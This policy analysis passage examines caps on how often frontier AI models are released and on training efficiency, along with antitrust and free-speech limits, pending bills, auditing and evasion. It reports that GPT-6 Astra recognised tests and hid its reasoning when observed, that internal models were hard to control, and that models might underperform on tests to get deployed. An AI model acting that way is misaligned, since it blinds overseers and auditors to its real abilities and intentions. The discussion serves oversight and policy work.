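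The upper layers can improve performance a good deal. Early evidence suggests that written instructions for a particular workflow raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. Automatic checking also helps. If a model solves a task half the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75 percent and a third to 87.5 percent. These gains may run out after a two- or threefold improvement in what a fixed model can do. Even so, a company could keep improving its product every week between counted releases. A regulator could count major harness upgrades as releases, but a harness may be only a few hundred lines of code, and customers can write their own.

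### An interval that grows after each release

The LessWrong proposal is a slowdown that companies might accept more readily than a pause. Each company would wait a minimum time between its own frontier releases. It would delay its next release by two weeks, then add two weeks to the minimum after each qualifying release, up to a negotiated ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the extra time for outside review, third-party attempts to make the model misbehave, and published summaries of its risks. Using the time this way would also make the agreement look less like a cartel holding back products. If one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their intervals.

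If I₀ is the starting interval and s the amount added each time, release number n comes after

T(n) = n × I₀ + s × n(n + 1) / 2

weeks, as long as the interval is below the ceiling. The post puts the current rhythm at four to six weeks. With I₀ = 6 and s = 2, the schedule is as follows:

| Release | Weeks since the previous one | Week of release | Week at the old rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
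| 2 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 44 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 | 18 | 78 | 36 |
| 7 | 20 | 98 | 42 |

A company would make 7 releases in 98 weeks instead of about 16. The ceiling makes little difference over that period, since lowering it to 12 weeks would allow only one more release. Reaching a ceiling of 24 weeks would take 144 weeks, or nearly three years. A legislator who wanted to slow releases to about twice a year sooner than that would have to use larger steps. Adding four weeks each time would reach the 24-week ceiling after 88 weeks.

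The post argues that Chinese developers would give up little by joining, because they are already several months behind and a delay of one or two weeks a quarter is small by comparison. That holds at the start, but by its seventh release, a company that would otherwise release a model every six weeks would be 56 weeks behind. Its seventh model would, however, be better than it would have been without the cap.

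The interval also applies to each company separately, so if five companies each released a model every 24 weeks at evenly spaced dates, the public would still get a new frontier model about every five weeks. A law could instead set common release dates, say two a year, but a company that missed one would have to wait six months for the next. Its managers would therefore be under great pressure to declare a model safe in time.

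The post cites the precedent of nuclear arms control, where rivals accepted gradual limits more easily than a sudden stop. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits on warheads and launchers. The comparison supports starting with small steps, but it is misleading in one respect, because an unreleased model, unlike a stored warhead, can help to build its successor.

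The proposal's strongest point is that release dates are public. Outside groups could monitor compliance without access to a company's code or chips, although they would still need capability or compute data to decide which releases count towards the cap. The post suggests that companies could therefore begin without government involvement.

### How often developers release models now

The table lists the main releases by OpenAI and Anthropic since the start of 2025. It leaves out most smaller models, Anthropic's restricted ones, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first released only to a limited group.

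| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) |
| April–June 2025 | GPT-4.1 (14 April) | Opus 4 (22 May) |
| July–September 2025 | GPT-5 (7 August) | Opus 4.1 (5 August) |
| October–December 2025 | GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
| January–March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March) | Opus 4.6 (5 February) |
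| April–June 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) |
| July–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| October–November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | Fable 5.2 (9 November) |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's releases were 41 days apart on average, almost exactly the six weeks in the worked example. Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2 were 46 days apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 12 to 84 days. An eight-week minimum, the first step of the proposed schedule, would have delayed seven of the ten follow-up launches in these two series. Google has recently released models even faster, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

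In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship text and reasoning models of seven developers. The average time between releases across all seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Each developer released models less often than that. With 23 releases among them in the first half of 2026, each launched a flagship about every 55 days on average, compared with every 106 days in 2025.

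SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that releases were accelerating at two developers but not at three others. The investor Tunguz, using a catalogue from the testing company Artificial Analysis, found that the number of models released per month had been flat since November 2025. That result and Segreto's can both be right if most of the acceleration came before then.

Tunguz also found that large steps at the frontier, of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, were typically about 3.5 months apart. If only steps of that size counted as frontier releases, the whole industry would make three or four a year, and a 12-week minimum between each company's releases would hardly ever delay one. If every numbered version counted, the same minimum would cut the number of releases from OpenAI or Anthropic roughly in half.

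### Why capability can rise at the same rate

Under a release cap, a company can still train models and deploy them internally without limit. Suppose that a company's best internal model improves by 12 points a year on a capability index, and that the company releases its latest model as often as the law allows. Each release then improves on the last by 12 × I / 52 points, where I is the number of weeks between releases. On average, the newest public model trails the internal one by half that amount.

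| Weeks between releases | Releases a year | Size of each public jump | Average gap between internal and public models | Internal growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points | 12 points |
| 12 | 4.3 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 12 points |
| 26 | 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 12 points |

Lengthening the interval between releases from 6 to 26 weeks makes each jump in publicly available capability more than four times as large but doesn't change the yearly trend. The public gets each level of capability about ten weeks later on average, and this delay does not grow from year to year. Under the three-point definition of a release, the company could also publish nearly three points' worth of small updates between releases, which would halve the jump at the next release.

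The example assumes that delaying a release has no effect on research. Some evidence suggests that even interrupting training has little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run and estimated that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A release cap lets both research and pretraining continue, so its direct effect should be smaller.

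A release cap would not restrict the AI-assisted research that worries Amodei, because that research goes on inside the companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that longer waits before public release do not count as pacing. The AI Futures Project lists public deployments among the things a pacing rule could target, but none of its main proposals targets them.

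A cap could also make progress look slower than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that frequent releases automatically look like faster progress in some statistics. One of its methods corrects for this by drawing a straight line between successive record-setting models, instead of keeping the score flat until the next release. With 26 weeks between releases, a chart of public models would be flat for half a year at a time, and officials might think the policy was working. A legal minimum gap could also hide a warning sign from outsiders. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggested that developers whose models help to improve themselves would release new ones faster and faster, and SwiftAlerts collected its data to test this.

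### Indirect effects on development

Developers do depend on releases for some things, so a cap could slow them indirectly.

New models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for chips. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that a company that holds back a model loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals with better ones. But that loss comes from acting alone. A legal cap would hurt any one company less the more equally it applied to all of them. If it held every company back equally, customers would have no better model to switch to, and most would keep paying for the one they had.

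Total spending on AI might still grow more slowly, because some customers are waiting for abilities that current models lack, but it is hard to say by how much. Experts interviewed for *‘Trading chaos for reliability’*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, expected users to notice little, since businesses are still adopting earlier breakthroughs. Investors did not seem alarmed by a short delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day it announced its postponement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Weaker demand could even backfire, because chips that would have served customers of a new model would become available for research.

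A cap would also reduce feedback from users. Millions of people find failures that a company's own testers miss, and developers can learn from records of how customers use a model. Customers would keep using older models, so the developer would still get data, but it would learn less about the weaknesses of its newest model. This would probably slow improvements in the reliability of products more than improvements in the capability of the next model.

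The effect on competitors is better documented. Judging by public release dates, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American companies' sixteenfold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain somewhat more, because they can also wait for training data and reinforcement-learning environments to become cheaper. If American companies held every model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the American lead might not shrink and could grow.

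A cap on frequency would have a weaker effect than the delay in that scenario. When a 26-week interval ends, the company can release a new model, and rivals can start learning from it at once. On average, the newest public model would be 13 weeks behind the internal one, compared with 3 weeks if releases came every six weeks. Distillers would therefore lose about ten weeks, not six months. They may also already be learning less from public models than before. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Customers can still see code and a coding agent's steps, and ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese developers have copied most.

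Supporters emphasise that a minimum interval between releases would allow more time for testing, but it does not guarantee that companies would use the time that way. A company could spend 25 weeks improving a model and one week testing it. To guarantee time for testing, the law would also have to require that the weights stay fixed for a certain period before release. Testing can also be inconclusive. According to Rodriguez, the testers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

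### Larger jumps and a wider gap

The drawback of a cap is that each release brings a bigger change. When models improve in small steps, security teams and ordinary users can discover a new kind of misuse while it is still fairly mild. A jump of six points takes away that chance, but it leaves them half a year to deal with the consequences before the next one. Schools or courts might prefer the longer wait because they need months to change a rule, but a team defending a computer network would probably prefer smaller steps unless it got early access.

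The more serious drawback is the gap between insiders and the public. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies' habit of holding their best models internally already adds about two months to their real lead over Chinese developers, which equals two points in the worked example. With a 26-week interval between releases, the company's staff would have a model two points better than the public one just after a release and eight points better just before the next. Until the better model was released, outside researchers could not study it, legislators would know little about what it could do, and its weights would be worth more to a thief. The waiting period for research use, described earlier, has the opposite effect because it lets the public have a model before the company uses it to build the next one.

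Whether a release cap is worth these drawbacks depends on which danger a government wants to address. A cap gives some protection against misuse by customers and against changes too fast for society to adjust to. It does almost nothing directly to prevent a company from losing control of a model in its own data centre. If that is the main worry, the larger stock of unreleased capability is a reason not to use a cap alone.

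### The nearest real cases

No developer has yet operated under a limit on how many models it can release, but releases were delayed, restricted or reversed several times in 2026.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months in all. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public, so holding back its best model did not make its releases less frequent.

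The preview gave defenders a head start, but they could use only part of it. By May, the first 50 or so organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser within two weeks of the announcement. But in September the security researcher Patrick Garrity reported that fewer than 1 percent of all the flaws found had a fix. People still had to confirm and repair most of them by hand, so more weeks between preview and release would help only as far as people could make the repairs. Despite the restriction, a few unauthorised users also reportedly got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

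The US government has so far dealt with individual releases, not with how often they happen. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A company that finishes a model every six weeks can give the government a month with each and still release one every six weeks. The framework therefore moves the whole release schedule back by up to 30 days without making releases less frequent.

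On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national, wherever they were, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that a government can quickly reverse the release of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, though it could not have done so with published weights. Taken literally, the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted access inside the company more than a release cap would.

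Lawfare reported that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. The analysis called the combined result a licensing system in practice. Bills now before Congress would replace it with formal powers to approve or block releases. For a release cap, the GPT-5.6 case mainly shows that a model's release date can be unclear. The law could count the model as released when the first approved customers got it or when everyone else did.

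Companies have also stopped releases voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Artificial Analysis was ranking the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. The public waited about ten weeks between the September and November releases, close to the second step of the LessWrong schedule, while OpenAI kept developing the model.

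Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. It had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. The company's releases have come 46 days apart on average, so the next would not have been due until about 25 December, and the pause has not yet had time to affect the interval between releases.

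The gap between internal and public models may already be much larger than two months of progress. On 24 November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A release cap would have the same effect if the required wait between releases were unlimited. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

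## Giving the caps legal force and checking compliance

Under the LessWrong proposal, companies would agree to start spacing out their releases before any law requires it. In the United States, that agreement could be illegal. A government can impose a cap without this problem, but it needs a statute that clearly allows one and inspectors who can see enough of a company's work to enforce it.

### What competitors may agree among themselves

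The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal almost regardless of the reason. They judge most other agreements by their overall effect on competition. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

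If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release a new model only every 12 weeks, a prosecutor could call that a restriction of output. An agreed ceiling on efficiency would be a promise not to use better technology. In 1969 the Justice Department brought a similar case against the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

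AI companies would answer that their agreement protects the public, whereas the carmakers' did the opposite. The Supreme Court left little room for this defence in its 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that nobody can justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

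Each company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pretraining run. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can probably share safety research and develop common tests, as long as each company decides for itself how to act on the results. The legal risk rises sharply once they agree on dates or rates, which either cap would require them to do.

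Amodei presumably meant this when he wrote in September that some of the coordination that would help with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The Indian Express reported that he also wants companies to work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

Informal support from officials would not be enough. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to stop prices from falling, and federal officials knew about it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the officials' approval gave the companies no protection, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

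Congress can authorise exceptions to antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. A bill from July 2026 would let AI developers share information about security threats, such as distillation by foreign rivals, and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). The bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour, so it probably would not cover an agreement to hold back products. A law that ordered every company to wait 12 weeks would need no exemption, since a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its competitors.

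### The administration's position

President Trump opposes slowing AI development. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he asked on Truth Social, his social network, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

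Later that month Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to read the reports. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* explains that it is voluntary. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

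The administration intervenes when a model worries it, as it did with an Anthropic model in June. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). So Trump accepts some checks on individual models, but he rejects restricting the pace of the whole industry, as a cap would.

Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Unless Trump changes his mind, a cap is therefore unlikely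 to become federal law before 2029.

### Whether the bills in Congress could support a cap

Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. To enforce a cap, the government would also need the power to hold back models and methods that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

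The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to giving such caps legal force. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. It would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development.

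This wording directly covers a limit on measured capability. Because training compute is an input, it also covers the shrinking compute allowance described earlier, in which the largest permitted training run gets smaller as methods improve. A direct ceiling on efficiency fits less well because efficiency is neither a capability nor an input, though CAISI could argue that capping it would limit capability growth. A minimum interval between releases fits worst, since a company's internal capabilities can grow at any rate while it waits.

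Much would depend on who chooses the number. If companies set their own bounds, CAISI needs the power to reject a lax one and a common way to measure growth, so that one company's 20 percent means the same as another's. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That delay is a problem because, at its average pace since February 2026, Anthropic would release about 12 more models in that time.

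Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A release cap would need a further power, to decide when a model comes out rather than whether it does. If the agency found a model safe but refused to approve it because the company had released another model five weeks earlier, the company would have a strong case in court. Congress could fix this by amending the bill to set a minimum interval between approvals.

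Slow reviews could also produce an unofficial cap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier blueprint, points out that a release gate is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to assess every frontier model. If reviewers fall behind and the law requires explicit approval, models will wait until the backlog clears, a delay that nobody chose. If the law makes approval automatic after a deadline, models will be released unchecked. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations for testing.

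The FRONTIER Act would be the weakest basis for a cap. As introduced in July, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A cap has to apply even when nothing seems wrong, so an emergency power cannot support one. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The audits in the bill could still produce records that a later cap would need.

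None of the three bills includes a ceiling on efficiency or a fixed interval between releases. The table shows how far their main provisions could support either.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Limit on capability growth | Efficiency ceiling | Minimum release interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Probably, as a shrinking compute allowance | Not clearly |
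| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Only by refusing unsafe models | No | With an added clause |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Only by blocking dangerous models | No | No |

Other proposals are narrower. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI models are automating the development of their successors, according to the Office of Congressman George Whitesides. That would give a regulator some of the data for setting a cap. Anthropic's own draft bill, which it circulated in October, would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that a judge would have to order the suspension. The government could not have used that bill to pace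 AI development, although Amodei had called for pacing a month earlier, and his November principles go much further than the bill.

### Free speech and the need for a clear statute

A company could challenge either cap under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this doctrine would apply to requiring approval before an AI release and to classifying AI research as secret.

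Mark and Scher first ask which parts of an AI model count as speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which only instruct a machine. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without the government licence then required. Courts sided with him, but their reasoning does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection anyway, so that courts do not strike down a law after companies have started to comply.

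An approval rule can survive even then, but the law has to set clear standards, require a prompt decision, and let companies appeal to a court, where the government must justify its refusal. A rule that applies regardless of what a model outputs is easier to defend than one aimed at particular content. The government has to show that the first kind is substantially related to an important interest, and that the second is narrowly tailored to a compelling one. A rule requiring tests for bioweapon instructions may well be the second kind.

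The harm need not be certain. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack. Mark and Scher think courts would accept this reasoning more readily for AI-assisted biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which may seem too abstract.

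On this analysis, one advantage of a release cap over an approval rule is that it depends only on the calendar, so no official has to judge what a model can say. But it also delays harmless models, and the government would have to explain what each week of waiting achieves. That will be easier if the law requires companies to use the time for testing. Mark and Scher warn that outright moratoriums come dangerously close to the most suspect kind of prior restraint, and a court might regard a 26-week wait as a short moratorium.

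How easily the government could defend an efficiency ceiling in court depends on how Congress writes it. A limit on the methods a company may use in a large training run mostly regulates conduct. A ban on publishing or discussing those methods would be a form of research classification and much harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which the government lost.

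In 1979 the US government won an order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Judges in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. When Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, they knew of no comparable demonstration of the harm AI could do. The government could now point to the attack on Hugging Face, but Amodei himself says it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

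Confidential registration of new methods avoids most of this problem, because companies disclose them only to the regulator, which would have to keep them secret. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to protect. A rule that forced companies to publish their algorithms, as in Plan A, could lead to similar claims.

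Both caps need a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency cannot make a decision of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it, so a regulator could not use a general duty to promote safety to impose an efficiency ceiling. Ordinary rule-making may also be too slow for AI. The statute could set the initial limit and its yearly schedule, and let the agency adjust them within a stated range.

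### What an auditor has to see

A release cap requires the least access to check. Anyone can note the date of an announcement, and outside testers can ask a model the same questions each week to see whether it has improved without one. An auditor still needs some internal records, including a list of the customers with early access. The company could also register a cryptographic hash for each version on offer, which is a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The hash shows that the weights have changed without revealing how the model works, but it doesn't show whether the change is large enough to count as a release.

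A limit on measured capability requires tests of internal models too, because a company may never release its best model. The AI Futures Project would let auditors see the evaluations of any internal model. The auditors would also need a list of all large training runs to tell whether a model is missing from the evaluations.

Auditors need far more information to enforce an efficiency ceiling. They have to see how many chips each run used and for how long, and count the compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any larger model that helped train the new one. They also need the code, the training data and the new methods, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A shrinking compute allowance requires the same access.

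They then have to compare the old recipe with the new one. Suppose a company plans a run of 10^27 FLOP and an auditor trains a model with each recipe at 1 percent of that size. The two test runs together use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than the estimated compute for GPT-4. The auditor would still have to extrapolate a hundredfold, and some methods gain most of their advantage in that range. A regulator could do this for a few large runs a year, but not for every experiment.

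### Embedded evaluators

To solve the problem of access, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the company. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, not just the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes station inside banks. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment staff, according to The Indian Express.

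In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and Amodei reported in November that the work had begun. OpenAI later made a similar promise. But Mowshowitz writes that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised. He attributes this to practical difficulties rather than bad faith, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders access to everything else is expensive and annoying.

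This shortfall matters much more for an efficiency ceiling than for a release cap. An evaluator can count releases and check who has early access without knowing how the company trains its models, but judging efficiency requires the secrets that companies are most reluctant to share. A law could compel access, and the SAFE AI Act would at least make government employees the evaluators. The accord leaves each company more freedom. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method.

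Payment is another weak point. Anthropic's October draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but evaluators who hope for another contract may still be lenient. Funding evaluations through a levy on all frontier companies, and having a regulator assign the evaluators, would remove most of this incentive.

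An evaluator who works at several companies will also learn each company's plans. If the evaluator passed information about release dates from one company to another, that could help the companies coordinate in ways antitrust law forbids. Using a separate team for each company would reduce the risk, but it would require more people who understand frontier training and do not already work for a developer.

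### Signs of evasion

Each cap encourages a different kind of evasion. Under a release cap, a company might call a new model an update or keep it in preview indefinitely. Outside testers would then see scores rise between counted releases, or find thousands of customers using the preview.

Companies might also split up so that each part gets its own allowance. Calero's remedy for compute caps was to combine related entities, and a law on releases could do the same, but defining which entities are related is difficult. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), for example, Representative Jayapal's proposal to license AI companies does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Auditors could look for supposedly separate companies that share weights, staff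 or chips, and for small companies whose models are much better than their own compute can explain.

Under an efficiency ceiling, a company gains by hiding discoveries from the regulator. To check for this, an auditor can train a few small models with the company's registered recipe and predict how well the large one should perform. If the real model does much better, the company may have left something out of the recipe. It may also have left nothing out, because some methods save a much larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. The regulator can therefore justify a closer look at the code, but should not impose a fine on the basis of this result alone.

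If a limit is based on benchmark scores, a company may want to show the regulator a low score while selling its customers a strong product. An auditor can compare the official score with the company's advertising, its statements to investors and its customers' results. A large gap would be suspicious, though it could also mean that the benchmarks test the wrong skills.

The AI Futures Project proposes adding private benchmarks to the measure, because a company cannot easily tune a model to questions it has never seen. If the test runs on the company's own computers, staff could record the questions. The regulator would have to run the test on a secured system and replace questions regularly.

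Written reports are easier to manipulate than tests. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law and keeps another that it uses "for real". Auditors should ask for the one that staff follow, though having two is not evidence of cheating.

### Models that underperform on tests

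A model can also score below its real ability because its developer trained it to, or because it holds back by itself. To detect this, the AI Futures Project suggests training the model a little more on the tested tasks, which should bring out an existing skill much faster than it could teach a new one. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that someone had trained the model to underperform. Both checks require deep access, and failing to bring out a skill does not prove that the model lacks it.

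Models that recognise tests make the problem harder. Rodriguez reported that GPT-6 Astra recognised them about half the time. Alignment tests often depend on the model behaving as it would if nobody were watching, so good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment when the model recognises the test.

Test awareness matters less when an auditor measures capability. The model can usually tell that it is answering test questions, but this makes its score misleading only if it also holds back. A capability limit could give it a reason to do so, since a model with the goal of being deployed might avoid a score that would delay its release. The Astra result does not show how often models hold back.

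Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, so an auditor who searches the written reasoning for a decision to underperform may find little evidence. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, similarly told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

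### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees may know about a violation that no test would find. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might suffice to verify how companies divide their compute, though it would prefer auditors. The lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Connecticut has passed a law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection at AI companies, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Neither state limits the pace of development.

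Whistleblowers work best when many people have to know about a violation. Dozens of people would probably notice an unregistered frontier release, but only a few may understand that a change to the training code breaks an efficiency ceiling. As AI models do more of the research, fewer employees will see each discovery. Jayapal's proposal would require executives to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This deters deliberate lies, but an executive can honestly sign a false statement if nobody has measured efficiency properly.

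Fines have to reflect both what a company gains by cheating and how likely it is to get caught. If G is the gain and p the chance of detection, the fine F has to satisfy

F > G / p

If an unregistered method saves a company $1 billion and auditors detect one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter the company. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, sets penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At $2 million a day, the penalties would take 2,000 days to reach $4 billion.

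That bill would also miss much of what a cap has to cover. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, these conditions exclude unreleased models and most newly released ones. The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, although the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it began inside a test.

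A regulator could instead forbid a company to use or sell a model that it trained or released in violation of a cap. The company would then lose its investment in the model, and for a frontier training run that loss could hurt more than years of daily fines. The penalty suits a release cap because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. It works less well for an efficiency ceiling because the researchers would still know the method that exceeded the ceiling and could use it as soon as the ceiling rose.

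## Estimating how much time a cap buys

The delay from a cap is the time between when developers would have reached a given capability without it and when they reach it under the cap. Much of that delay can disappear when the cap ends, because developers may have kept finding methods or finishing models that the law did not let them use. A delay is worth more at some capability levels than at others. A national cap may not slow developers in other countries.

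### How a delay becomes an overhang

Under the ceiling from the earlier examples, developers find ways to triple efficiency each year but may use only a 1.5-fold gain. After two years, they know methods 9 times as efficient as those they started with but use methods only 2.25 times as efficient. The overhang is therefore fourfold, and they can apply all of it in the first large training run after the ceiling ends.

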